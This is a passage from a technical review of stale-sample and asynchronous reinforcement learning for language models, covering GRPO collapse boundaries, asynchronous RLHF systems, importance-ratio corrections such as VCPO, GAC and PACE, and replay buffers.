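The exact agreement in the table comes partly from how Song and colleagues measured time. A collapse shows up in the rollouts only after the damaged weights reach the generator, so every recorded time is a multiple of $S$. The run with $S=32$ and $\eta=10^{-6}$ had already failed at its first refresh, and the damage could have happened anywhere in the preceding 32 updates. If all the Llama runs share one constant, it could lie anywhere between $2.88\times10^{-5}$ and $3.2\times10^{-5}$.

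Three values of $S$ are also too few to rule out other boundaries. A maximum learning rate proportional to $S^{-0.75}$ would fit all the Llama results just as well as one proportional to $S^{-1}$.

Every run in the grid at learning rates of $5\times10^{-7}$ and above collapsed. Because the grid has no fully online runs, it's unclear whether staleness or too high a learning rate caused this. Lanchantin and colleagues successfully trained with online GRPO at $10^{-6}$, but they used a larger model and a larger $\epsilon$. The evidence that staleness contributes to collapse comes from the two lower learning rates, where a shorter interval turned a collapsing run into a stable one.

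Song and colleagues ran most settings only once, but they repeated the $S=32$ runs of the 3-billion-parameter model with three random seeds. At each of the four learning rates, all three runs collapsed at the same refresh, so chance is an unlikely explanation for those results.

### A possible feedback loop

Song and colleagues propose that stale data can push the model further in whichever direction it has just moved. They split the average gradient into the gradient that fresh data would give and a bias from staleness. Under smoothness assumptions, they prove that the bias is at most a constant times $k_t\eta$. This bound grows between refreshes and returns to zero at each refresh.

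The proof limits the size of the bias but not its direction. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards is one way the bias could reinforce the direction the model is already going. Suppose the generator solves a problem 10% of the time and the learner now solves it 30% of the time. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is 0.30 at the old success rate and 0.46 at the new one. In a simplified version of GRPO with very large groups, dividing by the old value makes the update about 1.5 times too large. Reinforcement isn't guaranteed, because the effect reverses for success rates above 50% and clipping also works against it.

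To describe how such a push could build up, let $s_n$ measure how consistently the updates after refresh $n$ point in one direction, from 0 to 1. The proposed model is

$$s_{n+1}=\Phi(\gamma s_n+\rho_n),\qquad \gamma=c\,\frac{S-1}{2}\,\eta$$

Here $\rho_n$ is a signal that starts the movement and then fades. The constant $c$ is larger when stale data reinforces movement more strongly and smaller when gradients are noisier. The curve $\Phi$ rises towards 1 and levels off because the optimiser limits the size of each step.

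Song and colleagues use $\Phi(r)=r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ as one illustrative curve. If $\gamma=0.5$ and the signal has faded, a consistency of 0.5 shrinks to 0.24 and then 0.12. If $\gamma=2$, a consistency of 0.1 grows to 0.20, 0.37 and 0.59, and eventually settles at 0.87. The threshold between shrinking and growing is $\gamma=1$, which corresponds to a nearly constant $S\eta$.

Above the tipping point, the weights keep moving in one direction at a speed proportional to $\eta$. If the model breaks down after they have moved a certain distance, the time to collapse is proportional to $1/\eta$. Halving the learning rate then doubles that time, unless it also brings $\gamma$ below the tipping point. Below the tipping point, the updates mostly cancel and the distance grows much more slowly, which would explain why the long runs had not collapsed by more than twice the time the formula gives.

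The illustrative curve doesn't fit the collapse times. Given where the boundary lies, a run with $S\eta=3.2\times10^{-6}$ should have $\gamma$ of at most about 1.25 and a consistency of at most 0.6. At ten times that $S\eta$, consistency would be almost 1, so the weights should need much less cumulative learning rate to reach the same distance. The experiments showed no such difference. Song and colleagues show that other curves could jump straight from zero to high consistency, but they haven't measured the real one. They also haven't compared gradients from stale and fresh data at the same weights, which would test whether the bias reinforces movement.

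### Why gradient alignment warns late

If the updates in a failing run point in similar directions, the angle between successive gradients might be an early sign of collapse. Song and colleagues tracked the cosine of this angle, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. At learning rates of $5\times10^{-7}$ and above, the cosine stayed high for much of each short run. At $S=32$ and $\eta=10^{-7}$, just beyond the boundary, it fell to about 0.05 after the first gains in reward, as it does in a stable run, and rose again only shortly before the collapse.

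This may be because the cosine and the optimiser, Adam, give the network's weights different importance. The cosine depends mostly on the weights with the largest gradients, whereas Adam rescales each weight's update, so weights with tiny gradients can move just as fast. In one of Song and colleagues' illustrations, a group of weights has a signal ten times its own noise but contributes only a millionth of the total noise. Adam would move this group almost entirely in one direction, but the group would add only about 0.0001 to the cosine. A low cosine therefore doesn't rule out a collapse. A high one early on doesn't predict it either, because gradients also line up in stable runs while reward is rising.

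### Do the limits carry over?

The boundary varies so widely between set-ups that the Llama figure is useless as a general rule.

| Experiment | $S\eta$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, GRPO | $2.56\times10^{-6}$ | Stable for about 1,400 updates |
| Song and colleagues, GRPO | $3.2\times10^{-6}$ | Collapsed after 160 or 320 updates |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO on maths | $1\times10^{-4}$ | Stable |
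| Pan, GRPO | $1.28\times10^{-4}$ | No collapse in 100 updates |
| Pan, GRPO | $1.92\times10^{-4}$ | Collapsed after about 80 updates |

Pan's GRPO runs used school maths problems and a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$. At $S=96$, accuracy peaked at 73–74% and then fell below 30% with all three random seeds. The fall began before the first refresh, while the model was still training only on the starting model's answers. At $S=64$, new samples arrived before the point where accuracy began to fall at $S=96$, and the runs ended at 74–78%. However, a longer run at $S=64$ fell from a peak of 82% to 72% after 300 updates.

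Batch size may explain part of the difference from the Llama results. Pan used 128 answers per update, while Song and colleagues used 2,048, so the gradients in Song's runs should be about a quarter as noisy. In the feedback model, this lowers the boundary by a factor of four, but the observed difference is a factor of at least 40.

Pan also found that clipping never took effect in these GRPO runs. The software, verl, compared each token's probability with one recomputed from the learner's weights just before the update, instead of the one recorded when the token was generated. With one update per batch, the two probabilities were always equal, however stale the samples were, so no tokens were clipped even when the KL divergence between the generator and the learner reached 7 to 9 nats per token. Song and colleagues also used verl with one update per batch, so clipping may also have been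 inactive in their runs.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse to tokens in below-average answers to which the learner already assigns a much lower probability than the generator did. Clipping that works properly stops training from lowering those probabilities further, but when samples are very stale it also blocks useful learning. Widening the allowed range of the probability ratio from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored strong early progress, so the stale samples still contained something to learn.

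GRPO's performance declined without collapsing in an experiment where clipping worked. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 8,000 updates at each of several intervals $S$. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 42.6% at $S=8$, changed little up to $S=64$, and fell to 39.0% at $S=128$. Methods that correct for staleness can extend the range. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, report stable training on data at least 256 updates old.

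Much less staleness can still hurt performance. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), raising the number of updates per set of rollouts from 4 to 16 lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy under all three algorithms tested. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), a run with a lag of 8 reached a benchmark score of about 0.34, compared with about 0.30 for a run with a lag of 1, but its score then fell to 0.14.

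Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths problems with checkable answers. Of the runs covered here, only the chat runs by Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model. Song and colleagues recommend that developers find the boundary for their own set-up with a small sweep of $S$ and $\eta$, then test the chosen pair for the full planned length of training. A shorter test can miss a failure, since the Llama run at $S=32$ and $\eta=10^{-7}$ took 320 updates to fail.

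## Synchronous and asynchronous updates

Training systems use stale samples because generating and training use the hardware differently. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and for each token the processor must read the model's weights from memory. Training handles all the tokens of a finished answer at once, but needs extra memory for gradients and the optimiser's state. Engineers have therefore written separate software for the two jobs. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a popular generation library produced text from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as a popular training library did.

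Answers also vary greatly in length. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, cite measurements in which generation took more than 70% of the total time and the longest answers were over 20 times the median length. Adding processors lets a system generate more answers at once but does little to speed up any single answer.

### Two timelines

Suppose a developer has four GPUs that generate answers and four that train the model. An answer takes 20 seconds to generate on average, but the longest in each batch takes 60. Training on a batch takes 40 seconds.

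| Seconds | Synchronous: generating GPUs | Synchronous: training GPUs | Asynchronous: generating GPUs | Asynchronous: training GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60 | Write batch 1 | Idle | Write batch 1 | Idle |
| 60–100 | Idle | Train on batch 1 | Write batch 2 | Train on batch 1 |
| 100–120 | Write batch 2 | Idle | Write batch 2 | Idle |
| 120–160 | Write batch 2 | Idle | Write batch 3 | Train on batch 2 |

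The synchronous loop makes one update every 100 seconds. The generating GPUs are idle for 40% of that time and the training GPUs for 60%, so the hardware is idle half the time. The generating GPUs are also underused while they run, because each writes many answers at once and most finish long before the 60 seconds are up. The average slot is busy for only 20 seconds. Together with the 40 seconds of training, that makes 60 seconds of useful work out of every 200 available, or 30%.

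The asynchronous loop settles into one update every 60 seconds, which is 1.67 times as fast as the synchronous loop. The training GPUs are idle for a third of the time, and the share of useful work rises to 50%. But every batch after the first has a staleness of 1, because the generating GPUs start writing it before the latest update is ready.

The longest answer still sets the pace here. A system can avoid this by starting a new answer whenever a slot becomes free, which means that some answers will be several updates old when training reaches them. Lu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the time per update:

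$$T\le W+\frac{L}{\alpha+1}$$

$W$ is the time the work would take if spread evenly over all the GPUs, $L$ is the time for the longest answer, and $\alpha$ is the greatest staleness allowed. In the example, $W$ is 30 seconds and $L$ is 60 seconds. The limit is 90 seconds with no staleness, 60 at $\alpha=1$, 40 at $\alpha=5$ and 35 at $\alpha=11$, so most of the benefit comes from the first few updates of staleness. Lu and colleagues also found in practice that a small staleness limit was often enough for nearly the full speedup. Their system ran up to 2.24 times as fast as synchronous training on tasks with checkable answers, and up to 2.72 times as fast on tasks where the model acts in a simulated environment.

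### How much staleness preference training tolerates

Before building an asynchronous system, Noukhovitch and colleagues measured the harm from stale data on its own. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges and a smaller reward model trained on the gold model's preferences. In each round, they generated $S$ mini-batches of 512 summaries from the policy, then updated it once on each mini-batch, with $S$ ranging from 1 to 64 across runs. Every run lasted 256 updates, so at $S=64$ they generated new summaries only four times.

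With PPO and a 410-million-parameter policy, the win rate against human-written summaries was highest at $S=1$, almost as high at $S=2$, and lower at larger values. All the runs followed roughly the same curve of win rate against a measure of drift from the starting model. At a given amount of drift, a policy trained on stale data was about as good as one trained on fresh data, but it drifted less in the same number of updates.

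They then compared PPO with online DPO and RLOO, a simpler reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. PPO did best on fresh data, but both PPO and RLOO lost much of their performance as the data aged. Online DPO kept far more, and at $S=64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. The learning rate started at $3\times10^{-6}$, so $S\eta$ reached about 60 times the value at which GRPO collapsed in the Llama experiments described earlier.

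Online DPO trains on two summaries of each post, which might have given it an advantage. To check, the researchers also trained a model to imitate the better of two summaries. This model tolerated stale data poorly, so they suggest that DPO's robustness comes from contrasting a good answer with a bad one.

Training on old data also harmed larger policies less. With online DPO, the 410-million-parameter policy ended far from its best result at $S=16$ and $S=32$, whereas the 2.8-billion-parameter policy stayed close to its best even at $S=64$. A larger reward model reduced overoptimisation but did not reduce the harm from old data.

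### What one update of lag saves

Noukhovitch and colleagues' asynchronous system trained the policy on outputs from one update earlier, the smallest possible lag. On summarization, it matched synchronous training in win rate and drift at all three policy sizes, and was 25% faster at 2.8 billion parameters. However, the synchronous runs generated text with the training library, which was slower, so some of the speedup came from better software.

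A chatbot test with Llama 3.1 8B was a cleaner comparison because the synchronous and asynchronous versions both used the fast generation library on one GPU and trained on seven others. Both also used a reward model learned from GPT-4o's preferences. The table also includes a school maths test with a 1-billion-parameter model. Quality is the win rate against human-written answers for chat and accuracy for maths.

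| Task and method | Synchronous time | Asynchronous time | Time saved | Quality, synchronous / asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, online DPO | 230 min | 142 min | 38% | 57.2% / 57.2% |
| Chat, online DPO, second set of timings | 213 min | 154 min | 28% | 57.2% / 57.2% |
| Chat, PPO | 507 min | 446 min | 12% | 53.0% / 52.6% |
| School maths, online DPO | 218 min | 129 min | 41% | 52.2% / 52.6% |

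The paper's summary reports speedups of about 40% for chat and 70% for maths, but the chat figure is a reduction in time and the maths figure is an increase in speed. Both correspond to about 40% less time.

The lower chat figure is probably more accurate. In the synchronous run, each update took 21 seconds of generation and 33 seconds of training. Perfect overlap would have cut the total from 54 seconds to 33, a saving of 39%. The asynchronous run took 39 seconds per update, saving only 28%, because generation and training slowed each other down and copying the weights took time.

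If either generation or training is idle part of the time, a developer can use that time to speed up learning. Noukhovitch and colleagues used idle generation time to produce four summaries per post instead of two, then trained on the best and worst. This roughly doubled the reward gap within each pair. The policy reached the same win rate in half as many updates, which made the 2.8-billion-parameter run 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training, but it drifted further from its starting point. When training was idle instead, making two or three updates on each batch helped the smaller policies learn more from each summary, but also increased drift.

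### Systems that allow more lag

With a lag of one update, the model can train on one batch while generating the next, but each batch must still wait for its longest answer. The simplest way to avoid that wait is to discard unfinished answers once enough others have finished. But *DORA* points out that this removes many of the long chains of reasoning that the model most needs to learn from, and biases the batch towards short answers.

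Other systems keep the long answers and limit their age. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* describes AReaL as restricting how far generation can run ahead of training and using the oldest finished answers first. DORA runs several versions of the model at once. A long answer continues under the version that started it, while the newest version answers new prompts. DORA doesn't add another version until training has received every answer from the oldest version, so no answer can exceed a set age.

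On 128 GPUs, *DORA* processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training. It has also been used to train a model with about 500 billion parameters, and its developers report that full training runs in that setting finish two to four times as fast without loss of quality. In a controlled test over 100 updates, its reward curves stayed close to that of synchronous training, but it learned somewhat more slowly with a limit of 3 than with a limit of 1.

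PipelineRL replaces the generator's weights while answers are still in progress. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in its experiments. Suppose a 6,000-token answer begins under version 10 of the weights, and new weights arrive after 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. If training uses the answer at version 13, its three parts are three, two and one updates old, an average of 2. If version 10 had generated the whole answer, every token would have been three updates old.

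The drawback is that no single version of the model wrote the whole answer. The last third continues a line of reasoning that version 12 might never have started. To calculate how likely the answer was, the system has to record each token's probability as it is written. *DORA* reports that systems of this type must also reprocess the text so far after each change of weights, and that this work grows with the length of the text. In its tests on 64 GPUs, such a system took 18% longer per update than DORA did.

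### Importance ratios

Suppose the generator gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the learner, after several updates, would give B 30%. The stale data then contains too few Bs. An importance ratio corrects the proportions by weighting each sample by its probability under the learner, $\pi$, divided by its probability under the generator, $\mu$. Each B gets a weight of $0.3/0.2=1.5$ and each A gets $0.7/0.8=0.875$. In a large batch, the Bs then make up about $0.2\times1.5=30\%$ of the total weight, which matches the learner's rate.

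For text, the ratio is a product over tokens:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Tiny differences multiply. The table shows four answers whose ratios average between 0.998 and 1.002 per token.

| Average ratio per token | Ratio after 1,000 tokens | Share of total weight at 1,000 tokens | Share at 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.002 | 7.37 | 70% | 99.3% |
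| 1.001 | 2.72 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 3% | Almost 0 |
| 0.998 | 0.14 | 1% | Almost 0 |

The weights are correct on average over many batches, but in any one batch the update depends mostly on one or two answers. Effective sample size measures this problem. For a batch of $B$ samples it is

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals $B$ when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when one sample dominates. The four answers are worth about 1.8 equally weighted ones at 1,000 tokens and 1.01 at 5,000.

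Drift reduces the effective batch size. If the logarithms of the ratios follow a normal distribution, a large batch of size $B$ has an effective size of about $B\,e^{-2D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between generator and learner over whole answers. A divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, which reduces the effective size to 14% of $B$. Over 3,000 tokens, the effective size falls to 0.25% of $B$.

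PPO and GRPO avoid the long product by using a separate ratio for each token. This is less accurate, because a token's own ratio ignores how much the probability of the preceding text has changed. Another option is to cap the product. Capping the ratios at 2 in the 1,000-token example raises the effective sample size from 1.8 to 2.5, but the first two answers now count equally, although the first should count 2.7 times as much as the second. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off mathematically. A cap limits the noise in each update but adds bias, and the bias grows with staleness because more ratios exceed the cap.

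### Smaller steps when few samples count

Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths with a lag of up to 10 updates and a cap of 8 on each answer's ratio. This cap had delayed collapse longer than the other capping and filtering methods they tried. The effective sample size declined gradually and then plunged. The KL divergence between generator and learner rose sharply, and reward and test accuracy fell sharply.

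Their method, VCPO (variance controlled policy optimisation), shrinks the learning rate when the effective sample size falls:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\sqrt{\frac{\text{ESS share now}}{\text{ESS share with fresh data}}}$$

The "share" is the effective sample size divided by the batch size. If the share falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the learning rate drops to a third of its normal value.

VCPO also changes the baseline, the value that training subtracts from each reward. It replaces GRPO's plain group average with a weighted average that gives the most weight to answers with large ratios and large gradients. These answers cause most of the noise, and a baseline close to their rewards reduces their influence. Computing this baseline lengthened each update by 19%.

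| Task | Greatest lag | Accuracy, synchronous / VCPO | GPU-hours, synchronous / VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 10 | 38.4% / 41.9% | 143 / 90 |
| Competition maths | 10 | 72.0% / 71.6% | 134 / 93 |
| Harder maths with software tools | 2 | 26.7% / 27.8% | 420 / 169 |

The paper's headline speedup of 2.5 times comes from the last row. But the VCPO run reached its result in 220 updates, compared with 300 for the synchronous run, so each update was about 1.8 times as fast. VCPO also stayed stable with a lag of 128, although Huang and colleagues found that the speed gains had levelled off by a lag of 10.

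These results don't prove that a low effective sample size causes collapse. The effective sample size falls whenever the generator and learner move apart, so a low value could be a symptom of a policy that is already unstable. A lower learning rate would help in that case too, since it also reduces $S\eta$.

### Limiting repeated steps in one direction

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) argue instead in *GAC* that stale data biases each gradient towards the previous one, so the model takes many steps in the same direction and overshoots. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, the cosine between successive gradients stayed near zero with synchronous training. At a staleness of 16, the cosine rose at around update 80, and training collapsed at around update 150. Training collapsed at about update 220 with a staleness of 8, and at about update 130 with a staleness of 32.

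This conflicts with the Llama experiments by Song and colleagues, in which staleness did not affect when an unstable run collapsed, and the cosine rose only shortly before the collapse in runs just beyond the stability boundary. The cosine may therefore give an early warning in some set-ups and a late one in others.

GAC (gradient alignment control) measures the cosine between the current gradient and the previous one at every update. If the cosine is below a lower threshold, GAC leaves the update unchanged. If it is above an upper threshold, GAC skips the update. In between, GAC shrinks only the part of the gradient that points along the previous one. For example, if the lower threshold is 0.1 and a gradient of length 1 has a cosine of 0.5 with the previous gradient, GAC cuts the component along the previous gradient from 0.5 to 0.1 and leaves the perpendicular component, about 0.87, unchanged.

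Xu and colleagues tested GAC at a staleness of 16 against two other corrections, the method from *Prosperity before Collapse* and one that adapts GRPO's clipping limits. The table shows average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

| Model | Synchronous GRPO | Stale GRPO | Better of two rival corrections | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9% | 21.4% | 22.8% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
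| Qwen3 4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 49.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 49.8% | 53.7% |

GAC came within half a point of synchronous training for all four models, using the same thresholds throughout.

### Time spent writing and time spent waiting

VCPO and GAC change what the learner does with stale samples. PACE, the method in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, changes which samples reach it. It uses the distinction made earlier between writing and waiting, averaged over an answer's tokens:

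$$\text{staleness}=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t)}_{\text{while writing}}+\underbrace{(j-c)}_{\text{while waiting}}$$

Here $v_t$ is the version that generated token $t$, $c$ is the learner's version when the answer was finished, and $j$ is the learner's version when it trains on the answer. In the earlier example, if the 6,000-token answer was finished at version 12 and used at version 13, its staleness grew by one update while it was being written and by another while it waited to be used.

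Finished answers often wait in the queue when they don't need to. If the queue holds 150 answers and each update uses 50, a new answer waits about three updates. A long queue doesn't speed up training, because the learner is already busy, so PACE rejects the surplus. With a target queue length of 100, it would aim to reject a third of the answers until the queue shrank.

Rejecting the oldest answers would remove too many long ones. PACE counts waiting time in full but gives less weight to writing time if the updated generator still assigns similar probabilities to the text written so far. In the main maths test, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy was 41.1% for synchronous training, 36.3% for unfiltered asynchronous training and 41.3% for PACE. PACE's accuracy fell to 39.2% when it ranked answers by raw age instead, and to 36.2%, no better than without filtering, when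 the ranking ignored waiting time.

On a harder task, in which a 4-billion-parameter model wrote and ran code while solving problems, PACE scored 47.9%, compared with 45.1% for synchronous and 29.2% for unfiltered asynchronous training. In a timing test on six GPUs, an update took 97 seconds with synchronous training, 26 with unfiltered asynchronous training and 28 with PACE. The accuracy figures come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same benchmarks, so they may be slightly too high for every method.

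### How the corrections compare

He et al. compared VCPO and GAC on maths in a simulated asynchronous system where longer answers arrived later, with average delays of about 140 to 160 updates. Their method caps the average ratio of a group of answers instead of each answer's ratio. For example, if four answers have ratios of 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and the limit is 1.2, their average is 1.5, so the method multiplies all four by 0.8, which keeps their relative importance. The comparison also includes an existing method that drops any answer whose ratio is above the limit.

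| Model | GRPO | GAC | VCPO | Drop answers above the limit | Cap the group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 21.6% | 21.5% | 38.8% | 37.8% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.0% | 28.8% | 33.6% | 51.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.1% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 58.0% | 59.6% |

GAC did no better than plain GRPO, and VCPO did better than both. These delays were about nine times as long as those in GAC's own tests, so the results don't contradict each other, and Xu and colleagues had said that greater staleness needed further study. At such delays, correcting the ratios seems to matter more than correcting the direction of the gradient. But He and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, and different settings might have suited GAC or VCPO better.

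The same caution applies to the other comparisons, since each paper reported that its own method performed best among the asynchronous ones. For example, the method from *Prosperity before Collapse* handled data at least 256 updates old in its developers' tests, but in Xu and colleagues' tests it scored 2 to 5 points below synchronous training at a staleness of only 16.

VCPO and GAC are also based on almost opposite explanations of collapse. Huang and colleagues attribute it to updates that are too noisy, while Xu and colleagues attribute it to updates that are too similar to each other. Both could be right about different stages of a collapse, and tracking effective sample size and gradient alignment in the same runs would help show whether they are. PACE could be used with either method because it does not change the learner's calculations.

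A small lag is safer for most developers. Most of the speed gain comes within the first few updates of lag, so there is little reason to use a lag of 100 updates unless the hardware requires it.

### Maths rewards and preference rewards

The tests of VCPO, GAC, PACE and group capping all used maths problems with checkable answers. Noukhovitch and colleagues provide the main evidence on learned preferences. Their asynchronous runs lagged by only one update, and their tests with older data covered only short summaries.

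The maths results may not carry over to training with a reward model. Huang and colleagues left out the KL penalty because they found it held back learning, and the main PACE experiments also omitted it. A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy drifts, so a correction that keeps training stable for longer could give the policy more time to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A developer could put the penalty back, but these experiments didn't test that combination.

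Judging also takes longer. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, note that a learned reward model has to run a language model on each answer, which can take far more computation than matching a final answer. Human judges are slower still. If a person takes an hour to return a preference and the learner makes one update a minute, the two answers being compared are 60 updates old when the preference arrives.

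## Replay buffers: which old samples to reuse

Asynchronous training uses slightly old samples because fresh ones aren't ready. A replay buffer instead keeps samples after training has used them, so later batches can reuse them. Developers do this for three reasons, and each calls for a different rule about the age of the samples.

| Purpose | What the buffer stores | How old the samples can be |
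|---|---|---|
| Preventing forgetting | Prompts from earlier tasks, with good answers | Any age, if developers still want the old behaviour |
| Saving generation | Recent rollouts and their rewards | A few updates |
| Preserving diversity | Correct answers that the model may stop giving | Disputed: some methods keep only recent answers, others only answers from before training |

### Rehearsing earlier tasks

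InstructGPT's developers used an early form of rehearsal. Preference training had lowered the model's scores on public language benchmarks, so they mixed pretraining text into PPO training to limit the damage. When a model learns a series of tasks, ordinary replay similarly adds some of the earlier tasks' example answers to each new task's data.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the old prompts but replaced the example answers with the model's own. After each task, the current model answers prompts from the tasks so far. A scorer ranks the answers, and the method adds the best ones to the next task's supervised fine-tuning data.

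They tested this on TRACE, a benchmark of eight tasks that include summarising meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news. Each task had 5,000 training examples. With a replay budget of 1%, the model saw only 50 old examples during each new task, so by the eighth task it saw about seven from each earlier task. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average score at the end of training, followed by its backward transfer.

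| Method | 1% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | 62.6 / −4.27 | 66.1 / −1.37 |
| Own answers, high-scoring | 65.5 / −2.29 | 65.9 / −0.65 |
| Own answers, low-scoring | – | 65.0 / −3.47 |

Without replay, the average score was 55.0 and backward transfer was −13.93, so even seven examples per task prevented most of the forgetting. Replaying the model's own answers clearly helped at the 1% budget. At 10%, it roughly halved forgetting but did not raise the final score, which implies that the model scored about 0.8 points lower just after learning each task than it did with ordinary replay, and then lost less.

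A method can score well on backward transfer because it learned little and so had little to forget. Chen and colleagues also tested a method that keeps the model close to a teacher copy of itself. It had a backward transfer of −1.00 at the 1% budget, better than either form of replay. But it scored only 27.8 on meeting summaries, compared with 59.7 for ordinary replay.

Low-scoring answers caused more forgetting than ordinary replay did, even though the model had written them itself. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the size of the updates. A high-scoring answer is usually one the model already considers likely, so imitating it changes the weights very little and keeps the model close to its previous version. A low-scoring answer tends to be less likely, so imitating it causes a larger change. A simpler explanation is that imitating wrong answers teaches the model to give them, and the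 experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

This result shows that selecting good answers matters. It doesn't show that the method works because the answers are on-policy, as the paper's summary concludes, since both sets came from the same model. Selection needs a reliable scorer. Ranking answers by the model's own confidence instead of checking them hardly changed average results, but it lowered the score on one set of arithmetic problems from 67.7 to 59.6, because the model had been confident about wrong answers and replay reinforced them.

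These tests all trained models by imitation. In online preference training, a developer could instead store only the old prompts and have the current judge score the model's new answers to them.

### Following one batch through a buffer

GRPO normally discards each rollout after a single use, even though generating rollouts takes a lot of compute. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, tried to get more training signal from each one. They trained Qwen3 models on maths problems with a right-or-wrong reward. At every training step, the model generated eight answers to each of 256 problems. The table shows a typical batch for the 4-billion-parameter model.

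| Part of the batch | Rollouts |
|---|---|
| Newly generated | 2,048 |
| Dropped because all eight answers earned the same reward | 1,049 |
| Fresh rollouts kept | 999 |
| Replayed from the buffer | 500 |
| Total used for training | 1,499 |

The fresh rollouts that survive enter the buffer after the update. The buffer stores each one with its advantage (its GRPO score divided by the standard deviation) and the probabilities recorded when the model generated it. It removes rollouts more than ten steps old, so it holds about 10,000. Each step replays about 5% of them, so a rollout is replayed 0.5 times on average before it expires.

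Not all rollouts have the same chance. The probability of choosing rollout $i$ is

$$P(i)=\frac{|A_i|^{0.5}}{\sum_j|A_j|^{0.5}}$$

where $A_i$ is its advantage. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is $\sqrt7\approx2.65$, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. The correct answer is then 2.65 times as likely to return as any one of the wrong answers. It accounts for 27% of the replays from its group, up from 12.5% under random choice. The rule also favours a rare mistake on an easy problem, since that too has a large advantage.

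Fresh rollouts always make up two-thirds of the batch. When Yoo and colleagues instead drew the whole batch from a pool of new and old rollouts, the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell to 23.5%, compared with 26.7% without replay. With ten steps of history in the pool, only about one rollout in eleven would have been fresh.

The age limit also mattered. In single runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 15.8% without replay, 16.5% with a limit of one step, 16.6% with ten and 15.3% with 60. Raising the limit from one step to ten mainly increased the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts, from 29.6% to 32.4%.

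Across three seeds, the full method raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 27.8% to 29.4%. The standard deviation with replay was 2.3 points, so this gain is uncertain. A single run at 8 billion parameters showed almost no gain. The researchers conjecture that this is because the larger starting model solves more of the training problems, which leaves fewer rare correct answers to replay.

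Replay here adds to the usual work, since the system still generates 2,048 answers per step. Each step took 24% longer for the 4-billion-parameter model. When runs were compared after training on equal numbers of tokens, those with replay still led by 0.75 points on four contest benchmarks, although they had seen 14% fewer new problems.

### Replacing new rollouts with old ones

Tian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ReFlow*, used replay to reduce the number of new answers the model has to generate. When the learner is ready but too few new answers have arrived, their asynchronous system fills the rest of the batch with answers it has already used. These old answers can make up at most half of a batch and must come from the latest two versions of the generator. Each one has half the normal weight in the loss. In a batch of 256 new and 256 replayed answers of similar length, the replayed half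 therefore contributes a third of the gradient.

Their theory shows why some replay can help and too much can hurt. Let $a$ be the replayed share of the gradient, $v_F$ and $v_R$ the noise variances of the fresh and replayed parts, and $\Delta$ the bias from using old data. If the two sources of noise are uncorrelated and fresh data has no bias, the expected squared error is at most

$$(1-a)^2v_F+a^2(v_R+\Delta^2)$$

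Suppose both variances and the squared bias equal 1. The error bound is 1 without replay and 0.67 with a replayed share of one-third. Doubling the number of fresh answers would lower it to 0.5, so replay takes less work than collecting new data but reduces the bound less. If the squared bias exceeds 4, replay at this share gives a worse bound than discarding the old answers. The age limit is strict because bias grows as the policy moves.

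On maths problems, ReFlow processed 1.19 to 2.06 times as many tokens per second as the systems it was compared with. Those tokens include replayed ones, so the figure overstates how much new information the model receives. The time needed to reach a given reward is a better test, and ReFlow was faster by that measure too, with a similar final reward. When Tian and colleagues reused a fixed fraction of the previous step's answers without these controls, learning slowed and the final model was worse.

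### A loss designed for old data

Importance ratios become noisy as the generator and the learner move apart. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, chose a loss that doesn't need them. For the KL-penalised objective used earlier, trajectory balance can take the form

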